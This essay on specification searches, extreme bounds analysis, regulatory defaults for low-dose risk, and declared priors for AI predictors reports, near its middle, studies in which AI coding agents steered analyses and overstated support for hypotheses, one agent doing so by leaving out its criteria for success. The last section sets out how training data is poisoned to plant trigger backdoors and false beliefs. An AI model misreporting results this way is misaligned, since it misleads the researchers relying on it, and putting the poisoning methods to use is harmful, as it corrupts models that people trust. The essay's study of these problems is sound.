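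### Reporting one model out of many

A specification is the choice of variables, functional form and sample for a statistical model. In a specification search, an analyst tries many specifications and reports the one she likes best. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer (1983) described economists who fit perhaps thousands of models and publish one or a few. He thought these searches were often well intentioned, but they invalidate the usual measures of uncertainty, which assume the analyst had only one model. If a variable has no effect, a single test at the 5% level will wrongly show an effect 5% of the time. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. Specifications that share the same data aren't independent, which lowers this figure, but trying more of them raises it.

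Leamer argued that every inference depends on a prior, which Bayesians state and everyone else leaves implicit. Suppose an analyst gives a variable's effect a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. Making the prior infinitely narrow is the same as dropping the variable, and making it infinitely wide is the same as including it and estimating its effect from the data alone. Someone who reports only one of these regressions has adopted one of these extreme priors, though her real beliefs probably lie in between. In his 1978 book *Specification Searches*, Leamer described analysts who drop or combine variables until the estimates look sensible, a judgement that depends on a prior they never wrote down.

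His main example is a farmer who wants to know the effect $\beta$ of fertilizer on crop yields. Light also affects yields, by an amount $\gamma$, and the fertilized plots happen to get more of it: each extra unit of fertilizer goes with $r$ extra units of light. A regression on fertilizer alone then estimates $\beta + \gamma r$. Data on yields and fertilizer can't separate the two terms, so the size of the bias $\gamma r$ is a data-silent query. Leamer gives the bias a prior with mean zero and variance $M$. If $S$ is the ordinary sampling variance, the total uncertainty about $\beta$ is

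$$\text{variance} = S + M.$$

More data shrink $S$ but leave $M$ unchanged. If $S$ is 1 and $M$ is 9, the standard error is 3.2, and a hundred times as much data lowers it only to 3.0. An analyst who ignores light has set $M$ to zero and would report a standard error of 0.1 with the larger sample.

She might also wait to add light to the equation until fertilizer turns out to have the "wrong" sign. In this case, Leamer requires her prior for the effect of light, $\gamma$, to be consistent with her earlier prior for the bias. If she thought the bias had a standard deviation of 3, and $r$ is 0.5, then her prior for $\gamma$ must have a standard deviation of 6. This rule stops her from claiming, after seeing the result, that she had always expected light to have an enormous effect. Leamer admitted that following it takes "a discipline that is lacking even in its author."

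### How extreme bounds analysis works

Leamer proposed that analysts report how the answer depends on the specification, instead of defending a single one. His method, extreme bounds analysis, has four steps:

1. Choose the focus coefficient, which is the effect that the study is about.
2. Sort the variables into free ones, which every regression must include, and doubtful ones, which an analyst might leave out.
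3. Find the lowest and highest estimates of the focus coefficient over all linear restrictions on the doubtful variables. An analyst may drop any of them, or merge several into an index with whatever weights she likes.
4. Call the finding robust if both extremes have the same sign, and fragile if they don't.

Nobody has to run all these regressions, because the range has a formula. Let $b$ be the estimate with every variable included and $b_0$ the estimate with every doubtful variable dropped. Let $V$ and $V_0$ be their variances (calculated with the same error variance), and let $\chi^2$ be the usual statistic for testing whether the doubtful variables all have zero effect. The two extremes are

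$$\frac{b + b_0}{2} \pm \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{(V - V_0)\,\chi^2}.$$

The same range covers the posterior mean under every bell-shaped prior that centres the doubtful effects on zero, whatever its widths and correlations. Extreme bounds analysis therefore tests a conclusion against a large family of priors, even if the analyst doesn't think of herself as a Bayesian.

### Does capital punishment deter murder?

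Leamer tried the method on 1950 murder rates in 44 American states, using work by his student Walter McManus. The variables covered punishment (such as the chance that a convicted murderer was executed), economic conditions (such as income and unemployment) and social conditions (such as age and urbanisation). A regression on all of them implied that each execution prevents about 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. Leamer then invented five researchers who disagree about which variables are doubtful. The ranges below give the change in murders per execution, so a negative number means deterrence.

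| Researcher | Free variables | Range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | −22.56 to −0.86 | Robust |
| Rational maximizer | Punishment and economic | −15.91 to −10.24 | Robust |
| Eye-for-an-eye | Chance of execution only | −28.66 to 1.91 | Fragile |
| Bleeding heart | Economic | −25.59 to 12.37 | Fragile |
| Crime of passion | Economic and social | −17.32 to 4.10 | Fragile |

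Three of the five can find specifications in which executions cause murders. Leamer concluded that any inference about deterrence from these data was too fragile to believe.

The eye-for-an-eye researcher's result shows what a selective report can hide. The middle of his range is −13.4, so by the formula, dropping all his doubtful variables gives an estimate of about −13.5. Including them all gives −13.2. He could publish these two regressions side by side as proof that the choice of variables hardly matters, even though other combinations give estimates from 29 murders prevented to 2 caused.

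### Growth regressions

In the method's best-known application, in 1992, Ross Levine and David Renelt tested many of the variables that economists had linked to differences in growth between countries. Every regression included a few standard variables, such as investment and initial income, along with up to three others from a pool. Levine and Renelt only included or excluded whole variables, but they widened each range of estimates by two standard errors at both ends. Almost all the variables turned out to be fragile, and one of the few exceptions was the share of investment in national income.

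Xavier Sala-i-Martin objected in 1997 that the test was too strict, because one odd regression among thousands was enough to fail a variable. He kept three variables in every regression and tested 59 others, each with every possible trio from the remaining 58. That took 30,856 regressions per variable, or about 1.8 million in total. For each variable, he averaged the coefficient's distribution over the regressions and measured how much of it lay on one side of zero. Of the 59 variables, 22 passed a 95% test.

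Both papers used similar data but reached nearly opposite conclusions about how much economists knew, because they gave different weight to unusual specifications. Levine and Renelt let any single regression overturn a finding, while Sala-i-Martin averaged over regressions, which requires a weight for each and so brings back a prior over specifications.

### The wrong medicine?

McAleer, Pagan and Volker (1985), in *What will take the con out of econometrics?*, agreed that applied econometrics was in a poor state but rejected Leamer's remedy. An earlier discussion paper of the same title shows that the bounds are simply functions of the F-statistic for deleting variables (which is $\chi^2$ in the formula above, divided by the number of doubtful variables). On this view, the method adds nothing to traditional tests. That seems a little harsh, because a reader with the right regression output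 could calculate the range herself but would have to think of doing so, and the eye-for-an-eye researcher's two regressions would give her no reason to.

Their other objection, which is more serious here, is that someone has to decide which variables are doubtful, and that choice is as arbitrary as the selective reporting the method was meant to replace. Anyone who wants the evidence for deterrence to look solid can adopt the rational maximizer's list and truthfully report a robust finding. *Sensitivity Analyses of the Deterrence Hypothesis* also applies the method to well-known models of demand, production and investment in education to show what it calls inherent flaws.

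Leamer replied in 1985, in *Sensitivity Analyses Would Help*, that a conclusion is sturdy only if the range of assumptions is wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of answers is narrow enough to be useful. This standard is sensible, but people with a stake in the answer will disagree about how wide a range is credible, so it works best if someone without a stake chooses the range. Glaeser (2006), in *Researcher Incentives and Empirical Methods*, similarly recommends techniques designed on the assumption that researchers are opportunistic, which economists already assume about everyone else.

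*The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (Angrist and Pischke, 2010) credits better research design with most of the improvement since 1983. If a researcher assigns fertilizer to plots at random, light no longer varies systematically with fertilizer, so the choice of control variables matters much less. According to The Incidental Economist's *Leamer's EconTalk Interview*, Angrist and Pischke argue that Leamer was right about the problem but not necessarily about the solution.

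Leamer partly anticipated this in 1983, when he imagined a technician whose calculator overheats in the sun and produces "random" numbers that send no fertilizer to the sunny plots. He argued that randomisation makes $M$ small but never exactly zero. Even so, a small $M$ leaves little room for steering.

### Many teams, one dataset

Estimates can vary widely across specifications even when nobody is trying to steer. In 2018, Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. As Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) recount in *ForkSCOPE*, the estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly fewer red cards) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds), and 20 of the teams found significant bias. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, attribute most of the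 spread to an unclear research question. If they are right, the teams disagreed more about what to estimate than about the evidence.

In a larger study published in 2022, Breznau and colleagues asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. According to Balaji and colleagues, the team and model features the organisers had identified explained only 2.6% of the variance, and 95.2% remained unexplained.

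The organisers had also asked the researchers beforehand whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used these answers to compare 71 of the teams, which had estimated 1,253 models in total. Before adjustment, the average estimated effect was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. Adjusting for discipline, experience and team size widened the gap from 0.033 to 0.085 (standard error 0.031). A gap of 0.085 is the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of the estimates.

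Five design choices, including which countries to study and whether to measure immigration as a stock of residents or a yearly flow, accounted for about two-thirds of the adjusted gap. No single choice made much difference, but certain combinations did. Other researchers, who graded the designs without seeing the results, gave lower marks to teams at both ideological extremes than to moderate teams.

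Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced these numbers but dispute the conclusion. They say that an idiosyncratic coding of the variables effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis, and that the effect is no longer significant once those teams are included. In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny any coding error and stand by their conclusions.

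The dispute is about specifications. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 models and found an effect of ideology significant at the 10% level in 88% of them. Their critics ran 84 and found no significant effect in 81, according to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, which sides with the critics. The post also points out that the effect appears only after adjusting for academic discipline. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that only nine of the teams were anti-immigration. The effect looks fragile in Leamer's sense, but with so few anti-immigration teams, the data couldn't rule out a real effect.

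### AI agents as analysts

Researchers can assign instructions to AI agents, though they can't randomly assign political views to people. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets with four language models and five sets of instructions. Some instructions described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, and others told the agent to look for specifications that supported it. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the strongest instructions to search than under the most sceptical instructions, depending on the dataset. Describing the hypothesis as plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference.

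An AI auditor read the full transcript of each run and rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest instructions to search and 23% of those with neutral instructions. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap in conclusions but didn't eliminate it, so some of the steered analyses were good enough to pass the audit.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the immigration question to two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, running each 20 times per condition. When the prompt told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, the average estimate barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 for both agents. Another prompt asked for the defensible results that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code then declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, although the share of its estimates that were significantly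 negative rose only from 19% to 26%. Codex declared it supported in 5 runs, up from 3.

Claude Code mostly reached this result by leaving out the rule that would have constrained its conclusion. Twelve of its 20 plans didn't say what would count as support, and at least ten of those runs ended by declaring support. A reader who checked only the regressions would have noticed very little of this.

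In both experiments, giving an agent a goal to search for changed its answer far more than giving it a belief, which had little effect. A belief stated in a prompt differs from a Bayesian prior, which would have moved the answer whenever the data were weak.

Newer models search for a specification even when the instructions are fairly innocent. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. Four frontier agents reported a significant result between 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 98% of the time, and GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time.

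Gunsilius and colleagues also propose a correction that nobody could apply to a human analyst. They reset the agent and rerun it on many subsamples of the data. They then calculate how often it chooses the same analysis when that analysis looks favourable, and divide by how often it chooses it overall. Call this ratio $\lambda$. If the null hypothesis is true, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{p-value} \le p \mid \text{agent reports this analysis}) = \lambda\, p.$$

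An agent that ignores the results has a $\lambda$ of 1, and its p-value needs no correction. When applied to the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, even though it had explicitly tried to restrain its search. With that ratio, the correction would raise a reported p-value of 0.03 to 0.07. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings down to nearly 5%. It assumes that a person fixed the prompt before seeing any results, so it doesn't cover someone who keeps rewriting the prompt until the agent produces the result they want.

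A few choices can account for most of the disagreement between agents. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents test six hypotheses about a stock-market fund. On whether trading volume had grown, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, but at most 0.25 points among agents that made the same choice between measuring volume in dollars and in shares. Reviews by other AI agents left the disagreement almost unchanged. Showing the agents five top-rated reports greatly reduced it, but mostly because they imitated the reports. AI analysts may therefore agree only because they copied the same example.

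Gao and Xiao then used agents for a method closer to Leamer's original plan. One agent lists the defensible choices behind a published paper, another rates their validity before anyone has seen an estimate, and a third runs all the combinations that survive. Across ten published papers, this produced 1,755 estimates at a cost of tens of dollars per paper. In five of the papers, an explicit assurance of robustness failed on the paper's own data. Using agents partly answers the objection about arbitrary lists, because the person who wants a particular result no longer writes the list, though she might still choose the agent that does.

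### From a regression to a predictor

A developer can search over priors in the same way, by training several predictors that fit the data about equally well and releasing the one whose answer about late liver damage it prefers. The finding about verdicts also has a counterpart, even when the predictor returns only a probability, because the guardrail turns that probability into a decision. Somebody can leave the definition of harm or the threshold vague until they have seen the probabilities.

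Extreme bounds analysis is harder to apply to AI predictors. Leamer's researchers had only about a dozen variables to sort into free and doubtful, but a predictor has too many hypotheses for anyone to sort by hand. Also, when the data don't bear on a query, the predicted probability can range from 0 to 1 depending on the prior, so the bounds are informative only after someone has decided which priors are reasonable.

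Steering a predictor through its prior is in some ways more limited than steering a regression, because a regression usually answers one question and the prior affects the answers to millions. An economist can adjust her specification until the one coefficient she cares about looks right, without worrying about side effects. But if a developer distorts a general rule about drugs, the rule can conflict with the data on older drugs. Unintentional search should also be rarer with a predictor. An analyst drifts towards a result because she sees it every time she runs the model, but the people who build a predictor never see most of its answers. They do see the answers to their own test questions, which are likely to include the ones they care about most.

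But a steerer doesn't need to examine particular cases or know which answers will matter. Suppose a developer with investments across the drug industry triples the prior odds against late harm for every new drug. This divides the posterior odds of harm by three, so a drug that would have had a 30% probability of late harm now gets 12.5%. At a hospital with a 20% threshold, every drug that would have scored between 20% and 43% now passes. A log of the developer's work would contain no search for a favourable answer, only a decision about a general rule, made before the hospital asked its first question.

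## Default assumptions for risks at low doses

A public rule can shift thousands of answers in the same direction. For decades, American regulators have openly assumed that most cancer-causing agents carry some risk at any dose. They need an assumption because most of the evidence about these agents comes from higher doses than most people encounter.

### Three curves through one point

Toxicologists usually test a suspected carcinogen on groups of about 50 rats or mice, at doses high enough to give some of them tumours. The public may take in a thousandth as much. Suppose a dose of 1 gives tumours to 10% of animals that would otherwise have none. Two curves that pass through this point are

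$$R_1(d) = 1 - e^{-0.105\,d} \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_2(d) = 1 - e^{-0.105\,d^2}.$$

At low doses the first curve is almost a straight line, so halving the dose roughly halves the risk. The second is almost quadratic, so halving the dose cuts the risk to about a quarter. A third curve shows no risk up to a threshold dose of 0.1, then rises in a straight line to 10% at a dose of 1.

| Curve | Tumours expected in 50 animals at dose 0.5 | Cancers per million people at dose 0.001 |
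|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.6 | 105 |
| Quadratic | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Threshold | 2.2 | 0 |

The last column assumes that people respond as the animals do. If a laboratory tests 50 animals at half the dose, the probability that two develop tumours is 26% under the linear curve, 23% under the quadratic curve and 27% under the threshold curve. This result barely distinguishes between the curves, but the linear and quadratic curves differ a thousandfold at the dose the public receives.

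Data could in principle distinguish these curves, but it would take about 28,000 animals without a single tumour to reject the linear curve at a dose of 0.001. In the 1970s, a US government laboratory gave a known carcinogen to more than 24,000 mice, and even that experiment was designed only to measure risks of around 1%. Liver tumours increased roughly linearly with dose, while bladder tumours rose much more steeply at high doses.

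The differences are just as large with real data. In 1978, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences compared several curves fitted to data on bladder tumours in rats that had eaten saccharin, an artificial sweetener, and used them to predict cancers in people who consumed 0.12 grams a day. With the same conversion from rats to people, a curve that is linear at low doses gave about 1,200 cancers per million people, and a more sharply bending curve gave 0.001. Later research on how the tumours arise did more to settle the question than any curve. At very high doses, saccharin helps form crystals in rat urine that injure the bladder. This doesn't happen in people, and the US government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000.

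### Putting the assumption in writing

In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. The report listed dozens of points in a risk assessment where the science allows more than one answer and someone must choose. If an agency chooses case by case, outsiders can't tell whether it picked a dose-response curve on scientific grounds or because the curve would justify a particular regulation. The report recommended general guidelines that state in advance which option an agency will use. It defined a default as the option that seems "the best choice in the absence of data to the contrary." A default therefore works much like a published prior, together with the kind of evidence that would change it.

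The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revised its cancer guidelines in 2005. Under these guidelines, an assessor first fits a curve to the observed tumours and finds the dose that causes, for example, 10% extra risk. To be cautious, she takes the lower end of the confidence interval for that dose. Suppose it is 0.7 in the example above. The next step depends on how the chemical causes cancer:

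- If it damages DNA directly, or if nobody knows how it works, she draws a straight line from that point down to zero. A dose of 0.001 then carries a risk of 10% × 0.001/0.7, or about 1.4 in 10,000.
- If there is good evidence that it works in a way that isn't linear at low doses, she can divide 0.7 by safety factors instead. These are often 10 for the difference between animals and people and another 10 for differences among people. Any dose below 0.007 then counts as acceptable, including 0.001.

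The EPA often treats a lifetime risk above 1 in 10,000 as too high, so the same tumour data could lead to a clean-up under the straight-line method and to none under the more lenient one. The EPA uses the straight line by default when it doesn't know how a chemical causes cancer, and anyone who wants the more lenient method has to produce evidence of how the chemical works.

Chloroform, which forms when waterworks add chlorine to drinking water, did meet this standard. By 1998 the EPA had evidence that it causes tumours in rodents only at doses that kill liver and kidney cells, which then grow back. The agency considered raising its drinking-water goal from zero to 300 parts per billion, but kept it at zero. An industry group sued, and in 2000 a federal court struck down the zero goal because the law required the EPA to use the best available science and the agency's own analysis pointed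 to a threshold. The EPA later set the goal at 70 parts per billion. The industry group had an obvious stake in the outcome, but its motives mattered little because the court could check its argument against the EPA's own documents.

In *Science and Decisions* (2009), the National Research Council advised the EPA to keep each default unless an alternative is clearly superior. It also found undeclared assumptions, such as the EPA's treating untested chemicals as, in effect, harmless, which is the regulatory equivalent of leaving out a hypothesis.

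### The dispute over radiation

The longest-running argument about a default concerns radiation. Regulators use the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, starting from zero.

It is very hard to check this assumption at the doses the public receives. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, according to *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), a rule proposed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, reports the commission's estimate that 100 millirem a year, the legal limit for the public, would raise the lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. (A chest X-ray is about 10 millirem.)

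If each of a town's 100,000 people received 25 millirem a year for life, the linear no-threshold (LNT) model would predict about 88 extra cancer deaths, and a model with a threshold above that dose would predict none. But the town would have about 20,000 cancer deaths without the radiation, and chance alone would typically move that number by about 126. Small differences in smoking or diet would move it further.

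Defenders of LNT argue partly from biology. A single track of radiation can damage DNA, so a threshold would require either that cells repair all such damage at low doses or that a single track can't cause harm. The NRC cites its staff's earlier judgement that this is unlikely. There is also evidence from about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. In 2023, David Richardson and colleagues reported that deaths from solid cancers among these workers rose with dose. When they looked only at total doses below about 10,000 millirem, the estimated slope was steeper, though less certain. If the steeper slope is real, LNT understates the risk at low doses and isn't a worst case.

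Critics reply that cells repair damage and adapt to it, and that a line drawn mostly from data on atomic bomb survivors leaves this out. Some believe that low doses are even beneficial, an effect known as hormesis. Precautions against small doses can also do harm. In *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026), Kathryn Higley, who heads a national council on radiation protection, gives the example of a worker who puts on a respirator and full protective clothing. He moves more slowly, and the heat may hurt him more than a little radioactivity would.

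Expert committees have also disagreed after reviewing much the same studies. In 2005, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the evidence fitted LNT, while the French academies of science and medicine doubted that LNT holds below about 10,000 millirem. Their disagreement resembles the one between laboratories A and B, except that both committees published their reasoning.

### Who gains from the straight line?

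Each side has accused the other of serving an interest. The toxicologist Edward Calabrese argues that geneticists won acceptance for the straight-line assumption by misrepresenting the evidence. Hermann Muller ruled out a threshold for mutations in his 1946 Nobel lecture, although he had recently seen a fruit fly manuscript that seemed to show one. Calabrese also claims that members of an influential 1956 panel exaggerated the danger of radiation to get money for genetics research. The physicist Jan Beyea answered in 2016 that Calabrese had misread the historical record. Some of Calabrese's own papers acknowledge support from the ExxonMobil Foundation.

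NRDC's *The Trump Administration's Pro-Cancer Agenda* (2026) describes recent rollbacks of chemical and radiation safeguards as a campaign that industry has long wanted. NRDC, an environmental campaign group, also has a position to defend. But groups don't always take the position their interests would suggest. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance promotes new reactors, yet it supports keeping the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, according to McGuire, who writes for the group.

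Even if Calabrese is right about Muller, that would have little bearing on whether LNT is correct, because the case for it now rests mainly on studies of exposed people. Regulators can also examine a published assumption without first judging anyone's motives. In 2015, the NRC received three petitions to stop using LNT on the grounds that low doses were beneficial. It rejected them in 2021 with a written account of the evidence. An outsider who suspected the commission of bias could read that account and look for errors.

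### Keeping the model, changing the rule

In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump called LNT "flawed" and told the NRC to reconsider it. E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026) cites anonymous sources who said a draft of the new rule dropped the model. The version published in July 2026 kept it. The NRC explained that no alternative was ready for use in regulation and that scientists hadn't agreed on a threshold. It cited an analysis that found any threshold would be no higher than 1,000 millirem, well below the 5,000 that a worker may receive in a year.

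The earlier record probably helped to protect the LNT model. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) considers the proposal more legally durable because it agrees with the review that ended in 2021, and little new evidence has appeared since. If the commission had dropped LNT, it would have had to identify a change since 2021 other than the president's wishes.

However, the proposal drops another rule, which requires operators to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" even when they are under the limit. For example, nuclear plants currently aim to keep the public's dose from wastewater to 3 millirem a year or less. Under the proposal, Pappas writes, they would have to act only if the dose reached 25 millirem. By the commission's own linear estimate, receiving 25 millirem a year for life instead of 3 would cause about 77 extra cancer deaths per 100,000 people.

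The NRC thinks that the old rule no longer reflected what is reasonable, and that inspectors could enforce it inconsistently. It told McDermott that it expects doses to stay far below the limits anyway, partly because working in areas with more radiation is slow and expensive. In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists accuses the NRC of bending to political pressure while confirming the science behind LNT.

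A regulator can change what people have to do about a risk without changing its estimate of that risk. The same is true of a predictor with a guardrail. If Laboratory B kept its 80% probability of late liver damage but somebody raised the guardrail's threshold from 20% to 85%, the hospital's software would order the drug anyway. Declaring the prior would therefore not be enough, because a change in the threshold can cancel the prior's effect on what the software does.

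### Formaldehyde

The argument about formaldehyde, a chemical in glues and building materials, shows how much discretion a complicated model can leave to the modeler. In an experiment published in 1983, nearly half the rats that breathed air with 14 parts per million of formaldehyde developed nasal cancer. About 1% did at 6 parts per million, and none did at 2. This looks like a threshold, or at least a very steep dose-response curve.

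In 2004, Rory Conolly and colleagues, at an institute with chemical-industry funding, used a detailed model of cell growth to estimate the cancer risk to people from formaldehyde, and concluded that it was negligible at ordinary exposures. Kenny Crump and colleagues tested that conclusion in 2008 by slightly altering the assumed rates at which precancerous cells divide and die, for which there were no direct data. The altered models fitted the underlying data equally well, but their estimates of human risk ranged from below zero, meaning that a little formaldehyde protects against cancer, to 10,000 times the figure that Conolly's group had called conservative. Someone trying to steer the result could have done so through their choice of these unmeasured rates, and the biological detail would have made the choice look like science rather than policy. Nothing here shows that Conolly's group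 was trying to do this.

The EPA released a draft reassessment of formaldehyde in 2010 and finished it in August 2024, using a straight line based on cancer deaths among factory workers. In December 2025 the agency signalled that it would examine the chemical again (Campbell 2025, *TSCA*). In a draft released that month, it dropped the straight line and relied on a level meant to prevent eye and nose irritation, reasoning that this would also protect against cancer.

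The new approach may be better, since formaldehyde's effects in rats seem to depend on injury to the nose. But the 14 years between the 2010 draft and the final assessment show a weakness of letting people contest defaults, because anyone who benefits from delay can keep doing so.

### A declared default for an AI predictor

A developer could adopt the same practice for data-silent queries. The developer that secretly tripled the prior odds against late harm for every new drug would then have to publish the factor of three and give a reason for it. For late liver damage, a declaration might contain the following:

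1. **The questions it covers.** It applies to late harm from a new drug that nobody has followed for more than two years.
2. **The starting figure.** The predictor uses the share of older drugs in the same class that caused the harm. If 12 of 20 did, it starts at 60%. If there are fewer than five older drugs, it starts at 10%.
3. **The evidence for a departure.** The figure can change if laboratory work shows that the new drug lacks the chemical feature that damages the liver. A general argument that the drug is special isn't enough.
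4. **The label.** The answer reads "60%, by default", so that the hospital knows it doesn't come from data on this drug.
5. **The decision rule.** The declaration gives the threshold at which the guardrail blocks a purchase, and says who may change it.

This default is obviously biased. With a threshold of 20%, the hospital would refuse every new drug in the class, including the harmless ones, which might suit a competitor. But the manufacturer can see the 60% and knows what evidence would lower it. If the prior were undisclosed, as laboratory B's was, the manufacturer could only complain that the answer seemed too high.

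A steerer would probably manipulate the category boundaries instead. If a favoured drug belonged to a class with four older members, all of which damaged the liver, a minimum of five members would lower the drug's starting figure from 100% to 10%, while a minimum of three would leave it at 100%. Either minimum could pass for a harmless technical detail, so the developer should choose one before anyone sees which drugs it affects. The developer would also need a default for questions that fit none of the categories, or the predictor would repeat the EPA's old treatment of untested chemicals.

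Someone must also be required to answer objections. ANS's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* explains that the NRC has to respond to "significant, relevant comments" before it issues a final rule. The hearing may not be generous, though. According to ASNT, a professional society for people who inspect industrial materials, the commission refused to extend the comment period. But critics of a federal rule can also go to court, as the chlorine industry did. If a toxicologist objects to the 60% in a company's declaration, the company can ignore her unless a regulator or a contract with the hospital requires a reply.

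## Planting claims in the text a model learns from

Even if a company publishes its 60% default for late liver damage and answers every objection to it, someone can still steer the prediction by manipulating the records behind it. The default is 60% because 12 of 20 older drugs damaged the liver. If the reports of damage for nine of those 12 go missing, the same rule gives 15%, and a guardrail with a 20% threshold lets the new drug through. A language model is more exposed to this manipulation because it learns from text written by millions of strangers.

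### How text becomes a probability

A language model has no list of hypotheses with a prior beside each one. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of texts. Its loss is lowest if it gives each continuation the probability with which that continuation occurs in similar passages. Suppose $m$ pages discuss whether a drug damages the liver, and $k$ of them call it safe. If somebody adds $n$ more pages that call it safe, the best-fitting probability of "safe" moves from

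$$\frac{k}{m} \qquad\text{to}\qquad \frac{k+n}{m+n}.$$

If a model's probability that a drug is safe matches the share of its training pages on the drug that call it safe, planted pages have the most effect when there are few others. With 10 pages, four of which call the drug safe, adding 40 planted pages that call it safe raises the probability from 40% to 88%. With 10,000 pages, 4,000 of which call it safe, the same 40 pages raise it to only 40.2%. This is a rough guide, because a real network also generalises from text about similar drugs, and developers train it further before release. But it suggests that answers are easiest to steer on questions few people have written about.

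Planted text can harm a Bayesian predictor in three ways. It can change the prior if the developer starts from an existing language model and so inherits whatever that model learned. It can change the data if it is among the records the predictor conditions on. It can corrupt the labels if the program that separates facts from claims mistakes a planted claim for a fact. Most experiments so far concern what a language model learns, which corresponds to the prior.

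### Triggers

Many poisoning experiments don't try to change what a model says about the world. They plant a backdoor that a trigger phrase sets off.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of attack in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* to see whether poison in the pretraining text survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They trained models with between 600 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% of them poisoned. Three of the attacks used a trigger. Two of these still worked after the later training, making models produce gibberish or repeat a private prompt. The third, meant to make models obey harmful requests, had no measurable effect on safety.

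The fourth attack had no trigger. The planted conversations favoured one side of 50 product comparisons, such as HP printers over Epson, and the wrong side of 50 factual ones. After the later training, the models still leaned towards the planted answers, even on questions that weren't in the planted text. The largest model replied that Texas is slightly smaller than California. If Zhang and colleagues spread the poison evenly, each comparison got about a million tokens. They tried smaller doses only for the gibberish attack, which still worked at 0.001%, so that result is weak evidence about how much text it takes to plant a belief.

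At least for triggers, the number of poisoned documents is a better measure of the dose than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with up to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger. Using 100 poisoned documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In a related experiment, a trigger that made a model switch from English to German slowly lost some of its effect during further training on clean text.

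The formula suggests a reason to doubt that 250 documents would also be enough to change a belief. Ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger phrase, so $k$ and $m$ are both zero, and the planted share is 100% however large the rest of the collection grows. But many thousands of pages contradict a false claim about vaccines, and a larger collection contains more of them. For a drug that hardly anyone has written about, though, 250 documents could outnumber everything else. Souly and colleagues didn't test either case, because none of their attacks targeted a belief.

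*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a newer experiment on triggers, shows how little they affect ordinary use. After each of three later stages of training, the poisoned models produced the planted output 0.0% of the time on a test of ordinary requests for computer commands without the trigger.

### Beliefs

Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that they had replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with false claims about vaccines. Harmful answers rose by only about 5%, but the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that relied on those benchmarks wouldn't have noticed the problem.

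The most thorough study of planted beliefs is by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*. They took a finished model with 70 billion parameters and trained it further on documents that another AI had written, all of which treated some false claim as true. The claim usually began to take hold after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. (That is close to the dose per comparison in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, although the two set-ups differ a good deal.)

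Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model would apply a planted claim as well as repeat it. For the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, then checked which temperature its answer fitted. They also told the model that someone had trained it on something false and that it should reason from first principles, and they had a second AI argue with it over four turns. For most kinds of claim, the planted belief persisted through all of these tests. Letting a model reason for longer before it answered made almost no difference.

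Plausibility mattered a great deal. Slocum and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to tell planted falsehoods from true statements:

| Kind of claim | Example | Could a probe tell it from a true statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
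| Earlier event | A golfer turned down a move to a rival tour in 2022 | In two cases out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
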